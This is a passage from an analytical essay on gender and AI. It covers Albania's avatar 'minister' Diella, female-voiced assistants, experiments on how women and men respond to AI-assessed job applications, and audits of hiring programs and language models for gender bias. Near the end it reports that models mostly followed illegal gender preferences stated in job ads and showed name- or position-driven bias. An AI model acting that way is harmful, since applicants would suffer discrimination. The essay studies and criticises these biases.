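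Shehu reports that two months later, in December 2025, Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella. Prosecutors suspected irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure and services. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, relaying a report from an international network of investigative journalists, also mentions alleged cooperation with a criminal group. The agency was still under investigation in September 2026, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

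Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) describes Diella as a smokescreen for embezzlement, which goes further than the investigation does. Prosecutors suspect officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, but nothing reported so far suggests that anyone used Diella to do it.

Bisha sued the government, AKSHI, a private company and Rama. She says the contract she signed in December 2024 covered only one year's use of her face and voice on e-Albania. She is asking for €1 million in damages, and the government says her claim has no basis. Strangers have addressed her as "Minister Diella", and she told Shehu she had worried about what the avatar would say in parliament.

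### What the system did

There is no public evidence that Diella has ever awarded a contract. In February 2026, five months after the appointment, Shehu said it was still a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert she interviewed, said that nobody outside the project knew whether it had been trained to work independently. Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai that same month.

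Tika reports that in its speech to parliament, the avatar claimed 972,000 interactions with citizens and 36,000 digital stamps. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because e-Albania's existing software produced the documents, according to *Diella (AI system)*, and the chatbot guided people to them. Helping people use a confusing website is useful, but it has little to do with awarding road-building contracts.

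By late 2026 the government was expanding Diella's help-desk work. Rama announced that Diella would help people find a service and fill in the forms, and that 19 services had become easier to use (Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* (2026)). Diella was officially given the job of procurement, but its visible role there has been to announce a reform. In November the avatar appeared in a video presenting a new, centralised procurement model, as 24 Orë's *“Më pak burokraci”- Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri* reports.

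This makes one of the more serious warnings hypothetical for now. Kayser-Bril argues that an AI that did choose the winning bids could make corruption easier. Officials and companies that rig a tender today have to conspire, which is risky. If nobody could audit the AI, someone could tamper with its code or training data to favour certain bidders and leave no trace.

### Why designers choose women

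The dispute over Diella's gender continues an older one about voice assistants. In 2019 UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after the reply Apple's Siri used to give when a user called it a slut. UNESCO argued that millions of people were getting used to giving orders to a female voice that always obliged and met abuse with a joke, and that this could strengthen the belief that women should be helpful and submissive. It recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default, explore voices that are neither male nor female, and program assistants to discourage insults. In 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in American English and had users choose a voice instead.

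Companies had defended female voices by saying that customers preferred them. UNESCO replied that the preference depends on the task, since people tend to like a female voice when it is helping them and a male one when it speaks with authority. If UNESCO is right, designers follow the stereotype because it sells, and their products then reinforce it. Research cited by Bazazi and colleagues suggests that a female persona may also make software seem more human.

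None of this explains why anyone would present an AI in a position of authority as a woman, but two companies had done so before Albania. In 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese online games company, appointed Tang Yu, a virtual woman, as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. In the same year Dictador, a rum producer, made Mika, a Hanson Robotics robot with a woman's face, its experimental chief executive.

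Both companies gave their AI figureheads titles that greatly overstated their work. NetDragon presented Tang Yu as a tool for analysing data and speeding up routine work, and its human chairman stayed in place. Mika's tasks included finding possible customers and picking artists to design bottles, while Dictador's human executives kept the major decisions. An AI chief executive attracts press coverage whatever it does, and a striking female figure probably attracts more. These are also famous cases, so they can't show how often designers give AI leaders a woman's face. In 2023, Romania's government unveiled an AI adviser with a man's name, Ion.

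Diella may have a woman's face simply because AKSHI had picked it for an online assistant, the kind of product that UNESCO had complained about, before Rama made the assistant a minister. Keeping that face was easier than ordering a new one, and citizens already knew it.

### An honest face or an ordinary one

Tika considers the design deliberate. She argues that a female avatar suggests purity in a country where politicians are mostly male and have a reputation for corruption, and that the avatar's talk of "service" draws on the idea of women as carers. In her translation, the speech in parliament contrasted machines with "the inhuman decisions of men with power". Anyone who attacked the avatar then seemed to be attacking honesty. The people who design and control the system kept the real power, and could blame the algorithm if someone contested a tender.

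The first half of this argument, that a woman's face makes a machine seem trustworthy, has some experimental support. Players in Bazazi and colleagues' game expected female partners to cooperate much more often than male ones. But a procurement minister mostly has to turn bidders down, since only one can win each contract. Cui and Yasseri's small study suggested that people resent a refusal more from a female AI, and the larger follow-up found no difference. Neither result suggests that presenting Diella as a woman would make losing companies more forgiving.

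The second half of the argument is harder to attribute to gender. Rama's decree leaves a man in charge of the virtual ministry, but he would have the same control if the avatar were male. The female face matters here only if it conceals his control better than a male face would, and nobody has tested that. About two-thirds of Albania's cabinet ministers were women at the start of 2023, one of the highest shares in the world, so this is not simply a case of men governing behind a female avatar.

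Bisha's lawsuit is better evidence for the claim about power. If her account of the contract is correct, a government led by a man used a real woman's face and voice for a minister, and decided what that minister said, without asking her. The same could have happened to a male actor, but the case is still a concrete example of a woman supplying the appearance of authority while others exercised it.

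A female minister on a screen arguably helps make women in office look ordinary. People's image of a leader has become less masculine over the decades as women have taken more leadership jobs, and pictures of female leaders may contribute to that change too. Giving the government's first AI minister a man's face would have repeated the old image of who governs, and people may imagine a faceless machine as male anyway. By UNESCO's reasoning, a female voice that tells lawmakers what the constitution requires should be an improvement on one that only takes orders.

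This reply would be stronger if Diella did a minister's work. Seeing women lead presumably changes people's minds about women leaders, but Albanians who use Diella see a woman helping them with forms. Albania's cabinet also already has many women, so one more female face adds little.

Rama's own language also undercuts it. His joke about Diella's pregnancy described copying software as childbearing, and "her" pregnancy became the best-known fact about the minister. Cuddy and colleagues found that working women can also be seen as less competent when they become mothers. Gazeta Telegraf's *Rama* reports that in November 2026 he spoke of a Diella transformed into a "shërbëtore", a female servant. The word puts the minister back in the role that UNESCO objected to, although Albanian grammar calls for the feminine ending and politicians of both sexes like to describe themselves as servants of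 the public.

There appears to be no survey or content analysis of reactions to Diella's gender, in Albania or elsewhere, so the case can illustrate the dispute but not settle it. Journalists and commentators mostly describe reactions to other things. In *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet*, Vucicevic reports jokes and efforts to identify the woman the avatar was modeled on. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes pride among Albanians abroad and detachment among those at home, particularly in rural areas with poor internet access.

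The closest research is Beatrys and Peruzzo's *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?*, which analysed comments on a Brazilian bank's advertising campaign in which its female assistant talked back to users who harassed it. Many commenters responded with irony and hostility, which Beatrys and Peruzzo attribute to the assistant no longer being docile. People who post comments are seldom typical of the public. The campaign also had no male assistant for comparison, so some of the anger may have been at a bank lecturing its customers.

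Something similar could have influenced the reaction in the Albanian parliament, where the avatar also answered its critics and, according to SheThePeople (2025), said it was "hurt" by them. But opposition lawmakers had plenty of reasons to shout at an AI minister of any gender, including their opposition to the prime minister who had appointed it.

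## Job applicants who are assessed by AI

People can decide not to apply for a job because of what they think of the AI that screens applications. A woman who expects recruiters to be biased against her might prefer to have an AI assess her. But in surveys, women trust AI less than men do, so an AI might discourage her even more than a human recruiter would. Experiments on job applicants have found both reactions.

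### Who finishes an application

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, studied real applicants for a real job. In a project from November 2021 to February 2022, they advertised for a web developer on American job sites, and 726 people sent a CV and basic details. Women made up 24% of these applicants, about the same as their share of American tech workers.

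The researchers then emailed everyone an invitation to answer five interview questions in writing. In the email, they told some candidates that AI software would evaluate their answers and told the others that a hiring team would. Everything else about the application was the same.

Among candidates who expected a hiring team to assess them, 51.6% of women and 60.4% of men finished the application. Among those who expected AI, the completion rate was about 69% for women, 18 percentage points higher, and about 48% for men, 13 points lower. The effect of expecting AI differed between women and men by 30.5 points, with a plausible range of roughly 12 to 49.

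The direction of this result is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. The published rates imply that only about 50 women learned that AI would assess them, and that about 34 of them finished their applications. If they had finished at the same rate as women assessed by the hiring team, about 25 would have done so, which means the increase comes from around nine people. Women made up 29% of the final applicants under AI and 22% under the hiring team, a difference that chance could explain (p = .11).

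Avery and colleagues describe the decision to apply with a simple model. A candidate finishes the application if

P × V − C ≥ U

where P is the chance of getting the job, V is what the job is worth to the candidate, C is the cost of applying and U is the value of doing something else. Suppose a woman values the job at $1,000, the application takes $20 worth of her time, and she gains nothing by not applying. She should apply if her chance of getting the job is at least 2%. If she thinks a biased hiring team gives her a 1% chance and a program gives her 3%, she will apply only when the program does the assessing.

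The researchers surveyed 129 other American tech workers to find out what people infer from the use of AI. Women were 12 points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI (p = .05), while men expected about the same amount from both. Both sexes thought that more people would compete for a job if AI assessed the applications. Neither drew clear conclusions about the job's pay or status.

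Those answers could explain why women and men reacted in opposite ways. Extra competition lowers everyone's chance of getting the job, but women may have expected the reduction in bias to more than make up for it. Avery and colleagues suggest that men may also have reacted as they did because some count on charming a human recruiter. Neither explanation has been tested directly. In an exploratory analysis by race, candidates from racial minorities also finished more often under AI, and white candidates less often, which fits the idea that people apply where they expect less bias.

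### What evaluators did with the AI's score

Avery and colleagues then paid 507 people who worked in tech to each rate four of the applicants, two women and two men, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of these evaluators had hiring experience, and they knew that their ratings would affect who got the job. They all read each applicant's answers and a short profile. One group also saw first names, another also saw first names and the AI's score, and a third saw neither.

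Evaluators who saw only the names gave men an average rating of 74.5 and women 71.6. This gap of 0.15 standard deviations is small but statistically significant (p = .03). It was wider among the best applicants, where men were almost eight percentage points more likely than women to get a rating in the top tenth. When the researchers hid the names, the average gap shrank to 0.2 points, so the evaluators seem to have been reacting to gender rather than to weaker applications.

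When evaluators saw the AI's score, the average gender gap in their ratings was 1.1 points and not significant. The AI had rated the sexes about equally, giving women 32 and men 30. Avery and colleagues conclude that AI scores close the gender gap, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average gaps with and without AI scores did not differ significantly (p = .22). Evaluators who saw AI scores also disagreed more. The middle half of their ratings ran from 37 to 77, compared with 64 to 85 in the group that saw only names. This wider spread makes a gap of the same size harder to detect.

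At the 90th percentile of ratings, women's position relative to men's was significantly better with AI scores than without, by 6.6 points (p = .02). The evidence for hiding names is stronger. After adjusting for differences between the applicants, women did 3.9 points worse relative to men when evaluators could see names than when they couldn't, a difference of about twice the standard error. An employer could therefore start to remove this bias without AI by deleting applicants' names.

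AI scores seem to have mattered most to the roughly 40% of evaluators who thought men were better at web development. Among them, those who didn't see the scores rated women 5.6 points below men, compared with only 0.6 points below for those who did. The lack-of-fit model predicts this smaller gap when evaluators get specific evidence of ability. However, the researchers asked about these beliefs after the ratings. Some evaluators may have changed their minds about women's ability after seeing the AI's scores, in which case the evaluators who still thought men were better are not comparable to those who held this view without seeing the scores.

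Avery and colleagues also combined the two experiments in a simulation. At the 90th percentile of ratings, using AI for both steps raised women's share of applicants by 7.7 points, or 160%, which implies a rise from about 5% to about 12.5%. In the middle of the range, the increase came entirely from changes in who applied, but near the top, where employers choose whom to hire, it came mostly from changes in how evaluators rated applicants.

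### Interviews with a voice agent

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a more limited use of AI, where it conducts the interview but a person makes the hiring decision. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, on 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned each applicant who passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, a voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. At the start of each interview, Anna AI disclosed that it was an AI.

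Of the applicants who had to talk to Anna AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those who had to talk to a person. That is 12% more offers, or about one more for every hundred applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be employed after a month. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired through AI interviews were no less productive.

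When applicants could choose between a human interviewer and Anna AI, 78% picked the AI. They knew that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision either way, so their choice doesn't show that they would rather be judged by a machine. They also had a practical reason to choose the AI, which could interview them as soon as they received the invitation. The figure combines women and men, so we can't tell from it whether women were keener than men to avoid a human interviewer.

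Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the company's tests. Their average language score was 3.14 out of 6, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person. If employers noticed this, they could start to hold the choice against applicants. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* (2026) discusses this problem.

Jabarian and Henkel also asked applicants whether the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender. Of those interviewed by a human, 5.98% felt that this had happened, compared with 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI (p = .02). In an article from Chicago Booth, his university's business school, Jabarian cites this difference as a sign that the AI interviewer avoided some of the biases found in other systems.

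The result is weak evidence. It depends on 22 complaints about human interviewers and 62 about the AI, in a survey answered by about 2,250 people. That number of respondents is around 4% of the 53,660 applications that *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, counts in the main comparison. The respondents may not be typical, and the survey made many comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance. When asked about fairness in general, applicants rated the AI and the human interviewers about the same.

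Applicants may also feel discriminated against when they were not, or fail to notice when they were. A recruiter's tone of voice can make an applicant suspicious, whereas a voice agent that treats everyone with the same politeness gives little away. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, though both authors declare that they had no conflict of interest while it was under way.)

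### Why a machine can look like the safer judge

Whether women prefer to be assessed by an algorithm seems to depend on whether the human alternative is a man or a woman. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) reports three studies with 1,107 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. In the first, 76 unemployed women and 42 unemployed men chose whether an algorithm or a person would estimate their chances of finding work. They could win 50 cents if their estimate was higher than another participant's. The human evaluator was a man for some participants and a woman for others.

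In the second study, 164 women and 226 men imagined applying for their dream job and made a similar choice, with no money at stake. The table shows how many chose the algorithm.

| Participants | Human alternative was a man | Human alternative was a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed women | 66% | 39% |
| Unemployed men | 60% | 71% |
| Women imagining a dream job | 46% | 25% |
| Men imagining a dream job | 26% | 36% |

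Women chose the algorithm more often when the alternative was a man, by 27 percentage points in the first study (p = .020) and 21 in the second (p = .004). The evidence from the second study is somewhat weaker than its p-value suggests, because Pethig and Kroenung recruited 200 more people after an initial sample of 119 women showed a smaller, non-significant difference. They disclose this, but adding participants after a non-significant result raises the risk of a false positive.

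Men, like women, chose the algorithm more often when the alternative was someone of the other sex, which makes it less certain that fear of sexism explains the women's choices. The difference among men was about ten points in each study and not significant, but neither study had enough people to show that men and women differed. Both may expect better treatment from evaluators of their own sex.

Pethig and Kroenung attribute the women's preference to a belief called mechanical objectivity. People once assumed that photographs showed the world as it is because no person had drawn them. They may likewise assume that no opinions distort an algorithm's evaluation, even though people chose the data it learned from.

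In the third study, 288 women considered applying for an internal promotion. Their preference for the algorithm was half a point higher on a seven-point scale when the human resources manager was a man. This difference, about 0.2 standard deviations, only just reached significance (p = .0498). They rated the algorithm as more objective than a male manager and less objective than a female one, but chance could explain that pattern (p = .061).

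Even so, most people in the two studies with hypothetical scenarios preferred to be assessed by a human. Only a third of participants in the second study chose the algorithm, and the average answer in the third study favored the human. The women were not enthusiastic about algorithms in general, but they disliked them less when the alternative was a man.

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, cite research that found AI appealed more to women who had faced discrimination at work or who believed that AI could reduce bias. They also cite an experiment in which workers accepted a hiring algorithm more readily after learning that it did not use gender in its predictions.

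If people prefer algorithms because they expect them to be fair, they should turn against one that isn't. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,193 people in two experiments, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants read about an algorithm that treated all groups equally, one that favoured historically privileged groups, or an "affirmative" one that favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination. A control group was told nothing about whom the algorithm favoured.

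Participants approved of the equal algorithm and condemned the discriminatory one, which favoured the privileged, regardless of their own politics, race or gender. They disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In the hiring experiment, liberals liked it as much as the equal algorithm, while conservatives considered it as unfair as the discriminatory one. Lima and colleagues attribute this to differing views on which groups, if any, society has marginalised. Telling participants that hiring had been unjust did not change their opinions.

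An employer that adjusts its software to favour women could therefore gain the trust of some applicants and lose the trust of others. Calling the software fair would please nearly everyone, but applicants usually cannot check whether the claim is true.

### Why AI assessment can seem unfair

In most studies, people consider the same decision less fair when an AI makes it. Avery and colleagues list four studies with this result, covering hiring, promotion and firing. In one of them, women were more likely than men to call the use of AI in hiring unfair, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that women generally see AI as a way to avoid bias.

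People often complain that algorithms ignore context. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe research by Newman and others in which people saw algorithms as reducing a person to numbers and missing everything else. If an applicant spent two years caring for a sick parent, a scoring program may register only a gap in employment, while a recruiter can ask about it and consider her answer. This discretion makes human judgment seem fairer, but it also leaves room for prejudice, because the recruiter can hold the gap against her.

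According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, applicants judge fairness by whether the questions relate to the job, whether they had a chance to show what they can do, and whether the employer treats everyone consistently, explains itself and is respectful. AI has an obvious advantage in consistency, but it may leave applicants feeling less listened to. A woman who worries most about inconsistent treatment could therefore find AI fairer than a man does, even if they agree about its weaknesses.

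Irlenbusch and colleagues ran an experiment that contradicts the finding that AI attracts women. They had 1,191 people in the United Kingdom write a short application for a job based on doing sums. Each person belonged to a group of four and decided whether to apply. The applicant with the best-rated application received £16 and other applicants received nothing, while anyone who didn't apply received a guaranteed £4. Someone who cared only about average earnings should therefore have applied if their chance of coming first was above one in four.

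Each participant made this decision four times, for different combinations of human and AI evaluators. The AI was GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The table compares the results for purely human and purely AI assessment with those of Avery and colleagues.

| Experiment | Women, human | Women, AI | Men, human | Men, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery and colleagues | 52% | 69% | 60% | 48% |
| Irlenbusch and colleagues | 33% | 29% | 33% | 30% |

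In the British experiment, AI assessment reduced applications by 4.6 points among women (p = .010) and 3.2 points among men (p = .048). Irlenbusch and colleagues describe the effect as stronger for women, but the two declines differ by only 1.4 points. The standard error of that difference, estimated from the p-values, is roughly 2.4 points, so chance could easily explain it.

The drop in applications came mainly from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. Within this group, applications fell about as much among men as among women. The AI rated the women in this group higher than anyone else, yet only 19% of them applied when it was the sole judge, because they underestimated their chances.

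Involving a person helped most when that person made the final decision. When a human evaluator received the AI's scores as advice, neither men nor women applied significantly less often than under purely human assessment. When the AI made the final decision after seeing a human's scores, women applied significantly less often (30%, against 33% under purely human assessment). An employer that wants to reassure applicants would therefore do better to have AI advise a human evaluator than the other way around.

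The experiment also tested the fear of bias more directly. Some participants knew that evaluators would see their gender, and others knew it would stay hidden. Hiding gender should have encouraged women to apply if they expected human evaluators to hold it against them, but it made no difference to whether women or men applied.

These results may differ from those of Avery and colleagues because the jobs were different. Women who apply for work in web development have good reason to expect bias and may have met it before, while women doing sums for an online study may not have given it much thought. The British participants also compared human and AI assessment side by side, whereas the web developers learned about only one. Public experience of AI had also changed between the two studies, since the American experiment took place before the release of ChatGPT.

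Avery and colleagues' experiment was also more realistic, because it studied people who wanted an actual job, but it was less precise, because few of them were women who expected AI assessment. Irlenbusch and colleagues had about twelve times as many women deciding about AI assessment, but the most anyone could win by applying was £16. Together, the experiments suggest that AI assessment attracts women where they strongly expect human bias, and otherwise puts off some people of both sexes. An experiment could test this by advertising otherwise similar jobs in fields with many women and fields with few.

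People may also prefer an algorithm in advance and still be less happy with its decisions. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), participants chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute money among them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, though not because they worried about bias. Yet they viewed human decisions more favourably.

A rejection could have a similar effect. TUM's *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI interviewer appeared as a man or a woman with dark or light skin. Applicants trusted it whether or not it resembled them, but this changed after they were all rejected. Jabarian and Henkel, by contrast, found no sign that applicants' answers depended on whether they took the survey before or after the hiring decision. The rejected applicants in their study had less reason to blame the AI,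 because a person had made the decision.

### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

Applicants who trust an AI to be fair usually have little evidence that it is. The candidates in the web developer experiment knew nothing about how the software had performed, so women would presumably have applied just as readily if it had been biased against them. Its maker advertised it as unbiased but kept the details of its testing secret. The software rated women and men about equally, but other hiring systems have not always done so.

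People also seem to react less strongly when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had 804 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some participants read that this happened because a human resources specialist systematically gave women lower ratings, while others read that an algorithm did so.

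Participants then rated their anger, outrage and disgust from 0 to 100. The average was 73 for the human and 61 for the algorithm, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. The result had not been significant in an initial sample of 240 (p = .098), so the researchers enlarged the sample. But they found the same pattern in several other samples, including 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, where the gap was 0.26 standard deviations.

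Bigman and colleagues argue that people become outraged when they see a prejudiced motive, and that they are less likely to see one in an algorithm. In an earlier study, 230 participants rated prejudiced motive at 72 out of 100 for a human and 54 for an algorithm. They also considered the algorithm about twice as objective, although both had discriminated in the same way. People may instead look for prejudice in whoever built the software. In another of the studies, participants were more outraged when the programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

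The same group of studies suggests that the difference could affect the law, since participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. They also gave a company less credit when an algorithm, rather than its employees, reduced gender inequality. An employer might therefore have less incentive to make sure that an algorithm is fair than to make sure that human recruiters are.

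The explanation about motives is not settled. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants saw more sexism behind an algorithm's discrimination than behind a person's (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*). Bigman worked on both projects. The newer result comes from a short conference summary, which gives too little detail to show why the findings conflict.

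Even the lower level of outrage, an average of 61 out of 100, is a lot of anger, and the participants in Lima and colleagues' study firmly condemned discriminatory algorithms. But in both studies the researchers told people that the algorithm discriminated. A real applicant sees only her own rejection and can't compare it with how the software treated equally qualified men.

A female applicant may be less likely than a man to complain about a decision made with AI. In research described by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, men more often questioned algorithm-assisted decisions that seemed unjust to them. Women were more hesitant, even though they knew they could speak freely. If the same is true at work, an employer that waits for complaints could miss a bias against women that comparing its hiring rates for men and women would reveal.

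## How hiring systems and language models judge men and women

Amazon's experimental résumé-scoring program is the best-known case of a hiring program going wrong. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, to score new applicants from one to five stars. The program learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon neutralised those terms but could not be sure that the program would not penalise others. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) notes that Amazon abandoned the program after internal checks revealed the bias. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates, so the bias may not have affected any hiring decisions.

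### How a program learns a manager's bias

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally able women apply to a company, and its managers pass 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The selection-rate ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. The company then trains a program to predict from a résumé whether a manager would pass the applicant. If the program is given each applicant's gender, its most accurate prediction is a 30% chance of passing for a man and 20% for a woman. The company can't use these records to correct the gap, because they contain the managers' verdicts but no separate measure of ability.

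Deleting gender from the records may not help much, because colleges, hobbies and wording can act as proxies for it. If these proxies together identify an applicant's gender correctly 99% of the time, the program can separate a group that looks male (990 men and 10 women) from a group that looks female. Managers passed 29.9% of the first group and 20.1% of the second. If the program passes the two groups at those rates, 29.8% of men and 20.2% of women get through, and the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.68.

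Weaker proxies pass on less of the bias:

| Proxies identify gender correctly | Men passed | Women passed | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 29.8% | 20.2% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 0.77 |
| 80% | 26.8% | 23.2% | 0.87 |
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.00 |

These figures assume that the program passes people in proportion to their predicted chances. Employers usually take the highest scores instead, which can make the program more biased than the managers were. With proxies that are right 80% of the time, applicants classified as male score 28% and those classified as female score 22%. If the company passes the top 500 scores and nothing else separates the applicants, all 500 come from the group classified as male, which contains 800 men and 200 women. As a result, 40% of all men pass and 10% of all women, a ratio of 0.25. Real résumés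 contain much other information, which would mix up the ranking and shrink the effect, but a small difference in scores can still matter a great deal near a cut-off.

The company could train the program to predict something other than a manager's opinion, such as how much its salespeople sell, but it would have sales figures only for the people it hired. If its managers had held women to a higher standard, the women they hired would on average outsell the men, and the program might learn to favour women.

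### Whether a program's bias is easier to correct

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that bias is easier to find and correct in a program than in a person. A manager who turns a woman down can give a plausible reason and may sincerely believe it. With a program, an investigator can examine the training data, the outcome somebody chose for it to predict, and the score it gave each applicant. The investigator can also change one word of an application and run it again, thousands of times if necessary. In their view, a law requiring companies to keep these materials would make discrimination easier to prove.

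The imaginary company fits this argument well. Anyone who compared its pass rates would immediately see the ratio of 0.68 and could trace it to the decision to learn from managers' verdicts.

Critics reply that programs learn from an already unequal labour market. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, a 2026 report from King's College London, argue that AI trained on existing data absorbs gender bias and can amplify it in a "self-reinforcing vicious cycle". In hiring, that could happen if one program's selections became training data for the next. They also cite research in which British evaluators saw identical CVs prepared with AI. The evaluators were twice as likely to question the woman's competence, and they took the man's use of AI as initiative. A program trained on human evaluations would learn this kind of double standard.

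Biased software can also do harm on a larger scale than a biased manager, who affects only the people applying to one department. If hundreds of employers use the same program, it can reject the same woman from all of them. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

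Kleinberg and his co-authors are right that a program can be easier to examine, but someone needs access to it and a reason to look, and makers can keep their testing secret, as in Avery and colleagues' experiment. The argument also applies only partly to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Anyone can test one by giving it the same résumé twice with different names, but developers train these models on vast amounts of general text, so there is no single list of biased verdicts to replace.

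### Résumé audits of language models

In one of the best-known early audits, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They ranked résumés by how close each résumé's numbers were to those of a job description, running 27 tests across nine occupations. Men's and women's names did equally well in ten tests (37%), as Dunham reports in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026). Women's names did better in three (11.1%), according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026). That leaves 14 tests in which men's names did better.

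Some of these differences could arise because the models are sensitive to edits in general. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* found that the outputs of models of this type can change about as much after edits that have nothing to do with gender or race. But if this sensitivity were the whole explanation, women should have come out ahead about as often as men.

Chat models have mostly favoured women in recent audits. Gao and colleagues asked thirteen of them whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone interview for real entry-level jobs in the United States. They gave each model 48,048 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's. But OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured men. It invited only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a difference of 923 pairs, or 1.92% of the total. It treated the two applicants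 alike in about 95% of pairs.

Ten of the other twelve models, all released in 2024 or later, significantly favoured women. The smallest of these gaps, 0.18 percentage points, was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest was 5.80 points, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. However, they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 audit, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. The two audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also used different résumés, jobs and questions. A model's release date alone therefore doesn't seem to determine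 which gender it favours.

A preference for women is common in other audits too. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all the models favoured women, as reported by Hoffstedde and colleagues. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that interview rates favoured women and Black candidates by up to 12 percentage points once the prompts included realistic details, as described by Keita and colleagues.

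Comparing men only with women can miss an effect that names have on both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also included résumés without a name. A Gemini model gave one poorly qualified applicant lower scores when the résumé had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none. A Claude model gave a well-qualified applicant in human resources higher scores with a name of either gender than without one.

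### When the order of the names decides

In an audit, a model's preference for the candidate listed first or second can also look like a preference for a gender. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave six fairly small open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, they asked the model to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", then repeated the test with the titles in the opposite order. The table shows how often each model chose the woman in each order, and the last column gives the simple average of the two results.

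| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

Reversing the order of the candidates shows that Ministral almost always chose the candidate in a particular position. In the original order alone, its choices look extremely sexist. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi state in their summary that most of the models tended to favour men, but three of the six favoured women in both orders, and only Qwen and Llama 3.1 favoured men in both.

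The question they asked is also odd, because a recruiter seldom has to choose between two people knowing only their gender. A model that must answer has little else to base its choice on. Llama 3.1 declined to choose for about 6% of the advertisements, more than any other model. When an advertisement stated a gender preference, the models usually followed it. Llama 3.1 chose the man for 87% of the jobs whose advertisements asked for men and the woman for 90% of those that asked for women. An employer could therefore use a model to act on an illegal preference without a recruiter objecting.

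A model that chooses men and women equally often can still choose them for different jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for half of the advertisements, then measured how differently the two sexes were spread across occupations. On their index, 0% means identical spreads and 100% means no occupation has both sexes. The models scored between 21% and 38%. Most also chose women for jobs with lower advertised pay. The pay gap was about 9% for Llama 3.1, whose answers hardly depended on the order of the titles.

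### Management posts

If language models shared the stereotype of leaders as masculine, they should favour men most for jobs managing people. The best test comes from Japan, where women hold about 11% of management positions. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve men's and twelve women's names. The models scored applicants from 1 to 10 for four jobs, including finance manager.

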